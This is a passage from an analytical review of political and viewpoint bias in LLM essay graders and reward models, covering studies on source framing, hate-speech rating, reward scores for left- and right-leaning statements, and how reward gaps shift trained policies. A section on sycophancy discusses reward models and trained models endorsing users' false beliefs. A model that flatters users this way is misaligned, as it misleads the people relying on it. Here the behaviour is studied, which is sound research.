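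A grader that does not know who wrote an essay can still respond to clues about the author in the writing. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that scoring models pick up demographic cues from style, and tests whether style alone changes an LLM's grades. A preference for a certain style could easily be mistaken for viewpoint bias. If supporters of free buses tend to write formally and opponents informally, a grader that prefers formal prose will favour the supporters.

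### The group a text discusses

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested whether LLMs' severity in rating the hatefulness of social media comments depends on the group a comment is about. They used an existing collection in which people had answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. They had nine LLMs answer the same questions about 5,990 comments for which at least three-quarters of the human annotators agreed on the target group.

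They fixed each comment's hatefulness at the value estimated from human ratings, then fitted a many-facet Rasch model with a term for each combination of LLM and target group. In this model, a less severe rater calls comments hateful more readily. Of the 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 13, even at the loosest threshold they marked.

All nine LLMs flagged comments more readily overall than the median human annotator. All nine flagged comments about Muslims even more readily than their general severity predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jews. They generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally flagged less readily than predicted, and the less capable ones more readily.

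All these terms are measured relative to the human ratings, so the result for Muslims could mean either that the LLMs exaggerate hostility towards them or that the annotators underestimated it. But without human ratings, the pattern would have been hard to detect, because all nine LLMs deviated from those ratings in the same direction.

This study classifies texts by subject rather than position, so a comment attacking Muslims and one defending them both count as comments about Muslims. To test for viewpoint effects, an auditor could use the same statistical model with an essay's position in place of the target group, provided the human ratings were free of viewpoint bias. The auditor would also need to check whether the order of the questions affects the ratings. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order, the odds of a more hateful rating fell by nearly half for GPT-OSS 120B, though the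 effect was significant only in the four least capable models.

### The supposed source

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) varied the stated source of a text while keeping the text the same. Four LLMs wrote 4,800 statements on 24 disputed topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, once with no source and nine times with different sources, such as "a person from China" or another LLM, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

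All four models agreed less with statements attributed to a person from China. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, showed the largest drop, 6.2 percentage points below its ratings with no source. On international politics, its agreement fell by 24 points and Grok 2's by 14. In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty at 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China".

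Germani and Spitale suggest that the models expect people to share their government's views and mark down statements that do not fit. The effect extended beyond China. Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting universal healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the statement was attributed to an American. Reward models are usually not given the source of a text, but a writer may mention their nationality in the essay or the prompt, which could have a similar effect.

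When no source was given, average agreement was generally above 90%. However, the models were rating statements that they or similar models had written, and these often expressed views they shared. For example, all four models supported universal access to healthcare. The result therefore does not support the headline of the University of Zurich's research summary, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, which presents it as an absence of bias until the source is revealed. A fair test would include well-argued statements for positions the models reject.

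Taiwan was an exception. When no source was given, DeepSeek Reasoner's average agreement was 92% for its own statements on Taiwan's sovereignty but 56% for Grok 2's, some of which supported independence. Its written reasoning showed a conflict between assessing the argument and following the Chinese government's position. This suggests that a statement's position affected its rating. But the statements were not matched for quality, and the models were rating agreement, which is supposed to depend on a statement's position. A low agreement score is a viewpoint effect only if someone uses it to measure quality.

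### Tests of the position itself

A direct test would give a grader equally good essays on opposite sides of a question. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) comes close to this, using answers of at most 100 words to questions on which people have no consensus. One copy of a model writes an answer for each side, a second critiques the answers to keep them from conceding to the other side, and a third judges them. The judge either scores each answer from 0 to 10 or compares the two, and is told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth.

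These controls deal with length and hedging but do not guarantee that the answers are equal in quality. A model may argue better for the side its training favours, and a judge that is a copy of the writer may judge arguments by the same standards. Another condition avoids this problem by replacing the answers with single words, such as "Agree" and "Disagree". With no argument to assess, a consistent preference must come from the stance or the word itself. A judge that prefers one of these words might still score full essays fairly.

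*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) shows why unmatched texts are hard to interpret. An LLM judge compared arguments that models had made for and against positions they already held. It rated the arguments against the models' own positions as more relevant, clearer and better supported, with highly significant differences on all three. The comparison cannot show whether the models argued more carefully for positions they did not hold or the judge liked those positions better.

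The wording of a grading prompt can also introduce a preference. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) cites an experiment by Thelwall and colleagues in which non-neutral prompts biased LLMs' research-quality scores towards a paradigm (a general approach to research). This is closer to viewpoint bias than most of the biases above, though favouring an approach to research is different from favouring a conclusion.

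Public essay collections could support a larger test. Johnson and Zhang's essays came from one such collection, PERSUADE 2.0, whose prompts include whether students should be allowed to use phones in school. Feathers, in *Popular AI essay graders often disagree with humans, and each other*, describes the scoring of more than 2,000 PERSUADE essays. Two experts scored each essay, and a third settled any disagreement. An auditor could classify the essays on one prompt by the side they took, then easily compare the gap between machine and human scores for each side.

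Such a test could detect fairly small effects with 1,000 essays on each side. If the gap between machine and human scores has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.11 points on the six-point scale. It would show whether the machine favours one side more than the human raters do, after allowing for compression and style, but not whether the human raters were fair.

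Answering that second question would require matched essays. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* proposes a benchmark of essays with typical flaws, such as poor spelling or weak argument, for comparing scoring systems. The benchmark could also include pairs of essays with the same flaws but opposite conclusions. Some pairs should cover strongly disputed political questions, because a grader that is fair to both sides on school phones may still be unfair on abortion.

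## Controlled tests of reward models on opposing statements

Researchers have tested reward models on opposing political positions more directly than they have tested automated graders. The test texts are much shorter than essays, sometimes a single word, so they are easier to match but contain little argument to score. The tests all show that reward models have leanings, but the results seem at first to conflict about which ones.

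### 13,855 pairs of statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, appear to have run the first direct test. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, and asked it to keep the style and length similar. In one pair, the left-leaning position is that cheap, accessible public transportation would cut traffic and pollution, and the right-leaning position is that government should invest as little as possible in it and people should drive.

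Two of the researchers read random samples and found no statement that lacked a political position or took the wrong side. When they had GPT-3.5 label the statements in 300 random pairs as liberal or conservative, it gave the expected label about 98% of the time.

The researchers then scored every statement with three public reward models that other developers had trained on preference data. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was wider in larger models, but the three also differed in training data and method, so size may not be the reason.

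To compare topics, Fulay and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a statement's reward from the model, the topic, the political side and the combination of topic and side. For the three public models, the baseline effect of being right-leaning is −0.516 points of reward. Each topic then has its own adjustment, and the gap between the two sides on that topic is the baseline plus the adjustment. In this selection of topics, a negative gap means that left-leaning statements score higher:

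| Topic | Adjustment, public models | Gap, public models | Gap, models trained only on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −0.855 | −1.371 | −0.066 |
| Animal rights | −0.843 | −1.359 | −0.013 |
| Infrastructure | −0.566 | −1.082 | −0.037 |
| Labor unions | −0.153 | −0.669 | −0.232 |
| Death penalty | +0.033 | −0.483 | +0.151 |
| Immigration | +0.167 | −0.349 | −0.101 |
| Taxation | +0.641 | +0.125 | +0.031 |

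A topic can have a positive adjustment even when left-leaning statements about it score higher. This is true of immigration, where left-leaning statements score 0.349 points higher, but Fulay and colleagues' caption treats a positive coefficient as a sign that conservative statements score higher on that topic. Of the 15 topics in the regression, right-leaning statements score higher only on taxation, and only slightly. If the regression used one topic as its baseline, as is usual, the standard error of the taxation gap is about 0.12, so the true gap could easily be zero. Fulay and colleagues describe the bias as weakest or even reversed on taxes and the death penalty, but the reversal on the death penalty appears only in the models they trained on facts.

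Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.516 corresponds to a 63% chance that the model prefers the left-leaning statement, and the climate gap corresponds to an 80% chance. These conversions are rough because the three models score on different scales. The regression adjusts for differences in their average scores but not in their spread, so the model with the most spread-out scores has the most influence on the estimated gaps.

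Nobody seems to have published a rerun of this test on newer reward models. The three public models date from about 2023, so their leanings may differ from those of the reward models developers use today.

### Reward models trained only on facts

Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models without preference data, hoping to remove subjective judgment. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, facts from Wikipedia, scientific facts, and simple truths and falsehoods that other language models had written. One of the truths is that the British Museum is in London, and one of the falsehoods is that the Danube is Africa's longest river.

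The researchers trained each of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four datasets five times, on different splits of the data. In 11 of the 12, left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left. Because every size was trained on the same datasets, this trend is better evidence about the effect of size than the comparison of public models. It still doesn't fully isolate size, because the researchers retrained all the parameters of the smallest model but used a lighter method for the other two.

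The 12 results are not fully independent, because every model came from the Pythia family and scored the same statements. The regression results are also more mixed than the count. In the fact-trained models, right-leaning statements scored higher than left-leaning ones on five of the 15 topics, although most of those gaps were tiny.

Political content in the training data is an unlikely cause of the lean. Fulay and colleagues found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. They also tested whether style could be the cause. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more words like "not", a model could learn to give lower scores to text with those words, and so to right-leaning statements. They trained a much simpler program that uses only strings of up to three words. Its scores showed a similar lean when it was trained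 on the machine-written facts, but not when it was trained on the other three datasets.

That leaves most of the lean unexplained. In MIT News' *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias*, Yoon Kim, a computer scientist who did not take part in the research, suggests that because a large language model learns representations that are entangled with one another, training it for one task can bring out biases that seem unrelated. On this account, the original model would already connect "true" with "left-leaning", so training it to score true statements higher would also raise scores for left-leaning ones.

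### Seven reward models and 60 survey groups

To find out whose opinions reward models share, Elle compared seven public reward models with 60 groups of Americans on 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys. The groups were defined by traits such as age, income, region and party.

For each question, the reward model scores every answer option, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

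share of option c = exp(r_c) / (sum of exp(r) over all options)

Elle then compared these shares with the shares of a group's members who chose each option. To calculate alignment, divide the distance between the two distributions by the largest possible distance, subtract the result from 1, and average over all questions. For options that form a scale, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the distance depends on how much of one distribution would have to move along the scale to match the other, and how far.

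The ranking of groups by how closely they matched the reward models was largely consistent across models. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67 over all groups and 0.83 for political parties. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all groups matched equally well. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education. People with low incomes and those who chose "Other" as their party also matched closely, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views matched poorly.

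Elle also tried to steer the reward models toward particular groups by putting a short biography of a group member, an instruction to answer as a member, or a survey question and answer that revealed membership before each question. The changes were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the target groups better without steering. So there is no evidence that prompting removes the bias. However, Elle tested whether models could imitate particular groups, and an instruction to ignore the writer's position might work differently. Such an instruction might also work better on an LLM judge, which is trained to follow instructions.

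### Why the results seem to clash

Most Americans would not expect a left-leaning model to resemble less-educated Southerners. The choice of reward models cannot fully explain the two studies' different results, because two of Fulay and colleagues' three models, UltraRM and a small model from the OpenAssistant project, are also among Elle's seven. Both favoured left-leaning statements in Fulay and colleagues' study, and the ranking of groups in Elle's study was fairly consistent across models.

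The difference in method explains more. Suppose a survey asks whether buses should be free, and a reward model scores "yes" 0.2 points above "no". The softmax turns these scores into shares of 55% for "yes" and 45% for "no". Suppose also that 80% of liberals, 20% of conservatives and 50% of a third, divided group say yes. With two options, the distance between the model and a group is the difference between their shares for "yes". Alignment is one minus that distance, so it is 0.75 with liberals, 0.65 with conservatives and 0.95 with the divided group. The model leans left by Fulay and colleagues' method and best represents the divided group by Elle's, and both descriptions are correct.

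The result also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the ranking of the answers unchanged, but the shares would become 88% and 12%. The model's alignment would then be 0.92 with liberals, 0.62 with the divided group and 0.32 with conservatives, so liberals would replace the divided group as the closest match. Reward models differ widely in scale, which may be one reason Elle found that overall alignment depended mainly on the choice of model.

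If many of the seven models produce fairly even shares, they will all tend to match groups whose members disagree among themselves. That would fit the poor results for people with more extreme views, who presumably answer more alike, but nobody has shown that this happened. A simple check would be to rank the 60 groups by how close their answers are to an even split. If that order largely matched Elle's ranking, then Elle's ranking would reflect how divided each group is more than what its members believe.

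The questions also differ, since Pew's surveys cover science and personal relationships as well as politics, whereas Fulay and colleagues used only statements written to be partisan. Their method is more relevant to an auditor who wants to know whether one side of a dispute scores lower. Elle's results are a warning that a model can lean measurably to one side on partisan statements without resembling partisans on everything else.

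### Same preference data, different values

A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on large amounts of text, so it may inherit some preferences from that training. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary as the answer. A model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

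Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this on ten leading reward models, all built on Gemma or Llama. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and word lists that psychologists had compiled to measure values. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

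These differences do not line up neatly with left and right. On a second word list, about moral values, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Psychologists tend to associate care and fairness with liberals and the other three more with conservatives, so each family favored some values from both sides. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question asked about the best thing or the worst, so some models may give certain words higher scores whatever the question.

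Christian and colleagues traced the pattern for achievement and relationships back to the original language models. Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way in how likely they were to produce these words before their developers trained them to follow instructions.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. In further runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap shrank with more data, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. The choice of dataset mattered much less than the amount of data.

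That threshold did not hold for reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, which still differed from both the Llama-based and Gemma-based ones after 100,000 pairs. A gap also remained in two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. However, their training method was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, and it may also have preserved its values.

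A model that scores the word "Freedom" higher than "Love" might still score essays on free buses fairly, because a single word doesn't state a position. Christian and colleagues note that the 2025 study found similar patterns in answers several tokens long, but those answers were phrases rather than arguments.

### Opposite biases that cancel out

In *Misaligned by Reward*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models, 16 of them dedicated reward models, on stereotypes, safety and moral judgment. They did not test political positions, but they examined five of the reward models in detail for stereotypes, and that work shows several problems that a test of viewpoint would also face.

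Averages can hide biases in opposite directions. In one test, a reward model chooses between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical sentence to continue a text. Skywork-8B, a widely used model, preferred the stereotype 51% of the time overall, which looks almost balanced. But it preferred the stereotype in 64% of the pairs about gender and only 43% of those about race. Similarly, a reward model that favoured the left on climate and the right on taxation could look balanced on an overall political score.

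Prompt wording also affects the choices. Ghazaryan and Dönmez repeated the test with an explicit instruction to continue the text, which changed between 13% and 23% of the choices, depending on the model. One model's rate of preferring the anti-stereotype fell from 59% to 45%. In a separate test with male and female pronouns, rescoring the same sentences in batches of a different size changed between 2% and 20% of choices. Political gaps in a short-statement test could change just as easily, so an auditor should try several prompts and rescore some texts unchanged to measure the noise.

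The models that avoided stereotypes most strongly also ranked some irrelevant sentences above relevant but stereotypical ones. InternLM2-7B did this 56% of the time. A reward model might likewise show no gap between essays on the two sides of the bus question because it scores evasive essays above both. An audit that includes some off-topic or evasive texts would reveal this.

### Annotators, pretraining and style

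Preference annotators are an obvious possible source of the bias, since people tend to give lower ratings to arguments they disagree with. Reward models can learn annotators' biases. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary reward models on preference labels with a gender bias, and the models largely reproduced it. Fulay and colleagues also cite earlier research in which language models leaned somewhat to the right before fine-tuning and to the left afterwards, which suggests that something in later training moves them left.

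These tests do not isolate the effect of the annotators' politics. Fulay and colleagues' public models were all trained on preferences and leaned left, but the study did not compare them with reward models whose annotators had different opinions. Their models trained on facts also leaned left, even though no annotators had chosen between political texts. That lean was much smaller in points, but the two groups of models score on different scales, so the figures do not show how much preference data add to the lean.

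The best causal evidence on the source of bias is for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of general text. Christian and colleagues changed only the base model and got different rewards. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that the family of a reward model's base model predicted how well it avoided racial and religious stereotypes better than its rank on a standard benchmark did.

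But Christian and colleagues go too far in saying they have identified pretraining as the source of reward-model bias, at least if this includes the political bias that Fulay and colleagues left unexplained. Comparing Llama with Gemma can show only how they differ. If both learned from text that leans the same way, their reward models would share that lean and the comparison would not show it, just as comparing raters does not show a penalty they all apply. The fact-trained models are better evidence of a shared lean, but they all came from one family, Pythia.

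Pretraining and annotation may also interact. In Christian and colleagues' training runs, the base model mattered less as the preference data increased. If a large dataset contains few political comparisons, the reward model's political leanings may therefore still come mostly from the base model. This is a guess, but it could easily be tested by varying the number of political pairs and keeping the rest of the data the same.

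Some differences seem to come from neither source. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that some strong reward models preferred male pronouns and others female ones, although their training data partly overlapped. They suspect that such preferences depend largely on the individual training run. If so, a viewpoint effect found in one reward model may not appear in a closely related one.

Style is the least tested explanation for the public models. Fulay and colleagues' simple word-string program learned only from the factual datasets, so it can't show whether a reward model picked up stylistic habits from preference data. Such habits are common. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases related to length, overconfidence and flattery of the user, and a bias related to the styles of particular language models.

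Any of these could produce a false political gap. Fulay and colleagues' regression does not include length. In several of the nine pairs they print, the left-leaning statement proposes something and the right-leaning one objects to it. For example, one left-leaning statement proposes universal basic income as a remedy for inequality, and its right-leaning counterpart complains that it discourages work. A reward model that favours positive, constructive sentences would score the left higher on such pairs, regardless of any political bias. Testing topics on which the right makes the proposal, such as school vouchers, would help separate the effect of tone from that of political position.

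Length is easier to control for. Ghazaryan and Dönmez included the difference in length in a regression and repeated one comparison with sentences of equal length, and neither step changed their result much. The method in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), which has a language model propose possible biases, may help with features that nobody has thought of.

Current evidence shows that pretraining is a source of differences in values between reward models. Annotators are a likely source of political lean, but nobody has measured how much they contribute. An experiment could separate the effects of pretraining, annotators and writing style. Researchers would train reward models from each of two base models, some on liberal annotators' choices and others on conservative annotators' choices. They would then test the models on opposing statements before and after an editor rewrote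 both sides in the same style.

### The truth objection

A position may score lower because it rests on false claims. If so, the reward model is right to mark it down, and a developer who removes the gap in scores makes the model less truthful. Fulay and colleagues see a possible tension between truthful and politically unbiased models. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that aligning a model inevitably gives it a left-leaning bias. That claim covers more than truthfulness, because alignment usually includes goals such as avoiding harm, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about what counts as harm.

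Differences in factual accuracy could explain the gap for climate change, the widest in the public models, because one side's statements may deny well-established science. They are a less plausible explanation for animal rights, where the gap is almost as wide (−1.359 against −1.371 for climate change) but people mostly disagree about what animals are owed. The third-widest gap is for infrastructure, where disputes are largely about how to spend public money.

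The fact-trained models fit even less well with the objection that reward models favour the left because they have learned to recognise truth. If that were the reason, models trained only on facts should show the pattern most clearly on scientific questions, but their climate gap is only −0.066, close to their baseline of −0.050. They favoured the left most on labor unions and the right most on the death penalty, neither of which is mainly a question of scientific fact.

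This evidence has limits. Fulay and colleagues removed examples about climate change from the training data, which may have weakened any effect on that topic. They also acknowledge that their models may have learned quirks of the datasets rather than truth. The topics are also broad, so a statement about animal rights can include a claim about animals' capacity to suffer, and a statement about the death penalty can include one about deterrence.

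Testing disputes about values separately from disputes about facts would avoid much of the problem. Many of the existing statements mix the two. Whether clean energy creates jobs and whether a basic income discourages work are factual questions, but whether a country should accept slower growth in return for less inequality is a question of values. An auditor could sort the statements into factual and evaluative ones, or write new pairs in which both sides accept the same facts.

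For the bus question, both statements could start from the premise that free fares would raise ridership by 20% and cost the city $10 million a year. One would conclude that the money is well spent because poorer residents could travel more, and the other that the city should spend it on running more buses instead. Neither contains a false claim that the other avoids, so differences in factual accuracy could not explain a consistent gap in scores across many such pairs.

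A reward model that scores an essay lower for opposing a policy shows a viewpoint effect, even if opposition helps predict quality. It might do so because past essays against the policy contained more false claims, but the model would then also penalize an essay that has no errors. A human grader shows the same effect when deducting a point because a conclusion seems improbable.

Some positions are themselves factual claims, so the position cannot be separated from its accuracy. An essay arguing that the climate is not warming should score low for accuracy, and its score for argument quality depends on how strictly the rubric separates that from accuracy. For these topics, an auditor can check whether the reward model penalizes equally serious errors on both sides equally. If an essay for free buses claims twice the true increase in ridership and an opposing essay claims half, both should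 lose about the same amount, provided experts consider the two errors equally serious.

### From short statements to full essays

A one-sentence statement contains a position and perhaps a reason, but no extended argument to grade. If two such statements get different scores, the gap shows a preference between them. To call it a viewpoint effect, an auditor would also have to show that the statements are equally good, and "good" has little meaning for a bare opinion. In a full essay, evidence, structure and style also affect the score. They may reduce the influence of the position, or the position may affect how the reward model scores each of them. The gap for statements therefore cannot predict even roughly the size of the gap for essays.

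Reward models are also trained on responses to users' requests, so a political slogan on its own is an unusual input. An essay that answers a request to discuss free buses is much closer to their training data. A one-line instruction changed the results substantially in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests, so a reward model might score the same position quite differently in a slogan and in an essay.

Because GPT-3.5 wrote every statement, neither side benefits from a better writer or a more familiar model's style. But GPT-3.5 may not be equally good at writing for both sides. When Fulay and colleagues had another small language model classify the statements, it was less certain about the right-leaning ones. It gave them an average probability of 0.65 of being conservative, and gave the left-leaning ones an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal. Some right-leaning statements used the vocabulary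 of the left, such as one that defended school choice in terms of parents' freedom and values. Conservatives might not recognise these as the best expression of their views.

The test also covers fewer disputes than its 13,855 pairs suggest, because many pairs repeat the same dispute in slightly different words. The repetition helps average out the effects of particular wordings, but if a reward model gives low scores to one common argument about immigration, those scores will affect many pairs. An auditor interested in politics in general would learn more from adding new disputes than from rewording the same ones.

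Finally, the statements are nearly all one-sided, but a good essay often concedes a point or develops the opposing case before answering it. A test that compares only left with right would miss a reward model that gives lower scores to one side's conclusions when they are stated firmly but not when they are hedged. Gaebler and colleagues' reward model scores liberal and conservative argument separately, so it can distinguish an essay that develops both from one that develops neither. An auditor could use this distinction to compare firm and qualified essays of equal length and quality on each side.

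## What training experiments and deployed models show

How strongly a reward model's preference for one side affects the policy depends on the size of the reward gap between the sides, how far training moves the policy from its starting point, and whether the user has already chosen which side to argue. In experiments on sycophancy, political argument and gender bias, biased rewards changed what models wrote. Studies of deployed models also find political slant, but its cause is much harder to establish.

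### From a reward gap to a changed policy

Training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model has an exact solution. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes response y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets the price of moving. A small increase in p(y) changes the total at a rate of r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) − β. At the best policy this rate is the same for every response, because otherwise the policy could do better by shifting probability from one response to another. Solving for p(y) gives

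p(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two essays a and b, Z cancels, so training multiplies the starting odds by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). This is how a reward lead of 0.2 for essays in favour of free buses turned an even split into 88 to 12 in the earlier example, where β was 0.1. The same lead has very different effects at other values of β:

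| β | Odds multiplied by | For : against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55 : 45 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73 : 27 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88 : 12 |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 98 : 2 |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the 55–45 preference among annotators that created the gap. At any lower β it exaggerates that preference.

The shift also depends on how often the model took each side before training. At β = 0.1, a model that starts out arguing for free buses 95% of the time ends up doing so 99% of the time, while one that starts at 5% rises to 28%. A model that always takes the same side doesn't change at all, however large the gap.

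The 88–12 split is probably too pessimistic, because real essays differ in quality as well as position. If rewards on each side follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the formula still gives 88–12 at β = 0.1, but it also implies that the average reward on each side rises by ten standard deviations, which no real model could achieve. If training instead raises the average by G points, the same formula multiplies the odds by exp(0.2 × G), so a gain of three points turns an even split into about 65–35.

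Developers can also use a reward model without further training by sampling several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. With the same spread of quality, the best of 16 essays would favour free buses about 59% of the time, and the best of 100 about 62%. A small gap therefore matters most when optimization is strong or when the essays differ little in quality.

Even when one side's essays score higher on average, the trained policy can favour the other side. Suppose every essay in favour of free buses gets 0.2, while half the opposing essays get 0.4 and the other half get −0.4. The average reward is 0.2 higher for essays in favour, and at β = 1 the policy favours free buses 53% of the time. At β = 0.1 it opposes them 79% of the time, because strong optimization concentrates on the highest scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that average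 rewards determine the direction of the change under weak optimization, but a few very high scores can reverse it under strong optimization. An auditor should therefore compare the best essays on each side as well as the averages.

### When the user chooses the side

Many requests specify which side to argue. If every candidate response argues that side, a fixed penalty for it leaves the policy unchanged, because the penalty multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by the normalizing constant Z. The penalty also cancels in GRPO, a popular training algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt.

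A penalty that grows with the strength of the advocacy doesn't cancel. Suppose a firm essay has a reward of 1.0 before any penalty, a hedged one 0.8 and a refusal 0.3. The growing penalty takes 0.4 off the firm essay, 0.1 off the hedged one and nothing off the refusal. With β = 0.1, the shares of each response are:

| Response | Before training | No penalty, or a fixed one | Growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
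| Firm essay | 70% | 95% | 51% |
| Hedged essay | 25% | 5% | 49% |
| Refusal | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |

If the reward model penalises firmness only in essays against free buses, users who ask for an essay against them get a hedged one about half the time, while users who ask for an essay in favour get a hedged one 5% of the time. Refusals stay rare here because they score so badly that a refusal would beat a firm essay only if the penalty for firmness exceeded 0.7.

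The two kinds of penalty need different tests. Open questions show whether the policy favours a side, and paired requests, one for each side, show whether it argues one of them less firmly. A policy can pass either test and fail the other. The reward-model tests on opposing statements did not vary how firmly a full essay argues its side, so they can't show which kind of penalty is more common.

### Sycophancy as a worked case

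The closest worked example of optimization widening a reward gap involves sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer or asked whether the model was sure of its first reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

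The endorsements had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. So these reward models favoured agreement often enough to do harm, though not in general.

Shapira and colleagues then sorted the prompts by whether endorsements or corrections had scored higher, and applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different model. Larger values of N produced more sycophantic answers on prompts where endorsements had scored higher, and fewer where corrections had.

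This is weaker support for the theory than it may look. Choosing responses by reward necessarily favours whatever the reward model scores higher, so the test mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. The only evidence from actual training is one comparison, in which a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. That fits the theory but does not show that the reward gap caused the increase.

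The researchers also trace the gap to annotators. Only comparisons between an endorsement and a correction can create it, and under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average log odds in those comparisons determine its direction. Checking a preference dataset by counting wins can therefore give the wrong direction for the bias. Suppose annotators prefer essays for free buses 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the comparisons with opposing essays, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, perhaps because the supporting essays in that tenth are offensive. Supporting essays win 54% of comparisons overall, yet their average reward is about 0.1 lower.

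Sycophancy differs from a viewpoint effect because the preferred side depends on the user's opinion. A sycophantic reward model prefers essays for free buses when the user supports them and essays against them when the user is opposed, so it can show no overall preference when the two groups are weighted equally. But if 70% of the users who state an opinion support free buses, the model will appear to favor free buses in most of those conversations. To separate the two effects, an auditor has to test the same question with a supportive user, an opposed user and a user who states no opinion.

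Annotators may prefer agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the effect of shared belief is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, and that using separate annotators would reduce sycophancy. Even if so, separate annotators would not remove a viewpoint effect. If most of them support free buses, they will tend to prefer essays in favour of free buses, whatever the user thinks.

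### Changing the reward on purpose

Gaebler and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a politically tilted reward produces a politically tilted policy. Their reward is a weighted sum of scores on 89 rubric items drawn from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The rubric scores liberal and conservative argument separately. The researchers raised the weight on one or the other, lowered the opposing weight by the same amount, and left the remaining weights unchanged.

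They used three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. For each of 1,000 political questions, they used the modified reward to pick the best response from a pool of responses that argued each side with varying strength. They then fine-tuned each model to imitate the chosen responses. To measure the result, they had another language model judge whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each new answer better.

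All three models moved in the intended direction. They also moved on seven groups of topics absent from the training questions, including abortion, guns and climate. The range from most liberal to most conservative was about as wide as that among existing models from various companies, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the existing models' range.

Since the questions, response pools and training method stayed the same, the change in reward must have caused the shift. But the rewards were much more lopsided than an accidental viewpoint effect is likely to be. At the smallest tilt Gaebler and colleagues tried, a response gained one standard deviation of reward if it scored one level higher on conservative argument and one level lower on liberal argument. A lead of 0.2 points is a fifth of that if rewards have a standard deviation of one point. The policy also imitated responses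 from a fixed pool instead of generating its own and learning from their scores. Gaebler and colleagues leave open how their rewards would behave in that more usual kind of training.

Increasing the reward for helpfulness also made some models' answers more liberal, most clearly in Gemma when the reward strongly favoured conservative argument. This side result may matter more to developers who don't want to change a model's politics, because it shows that adjusting a criterion that isn't explicitly political can change a model's political slant.

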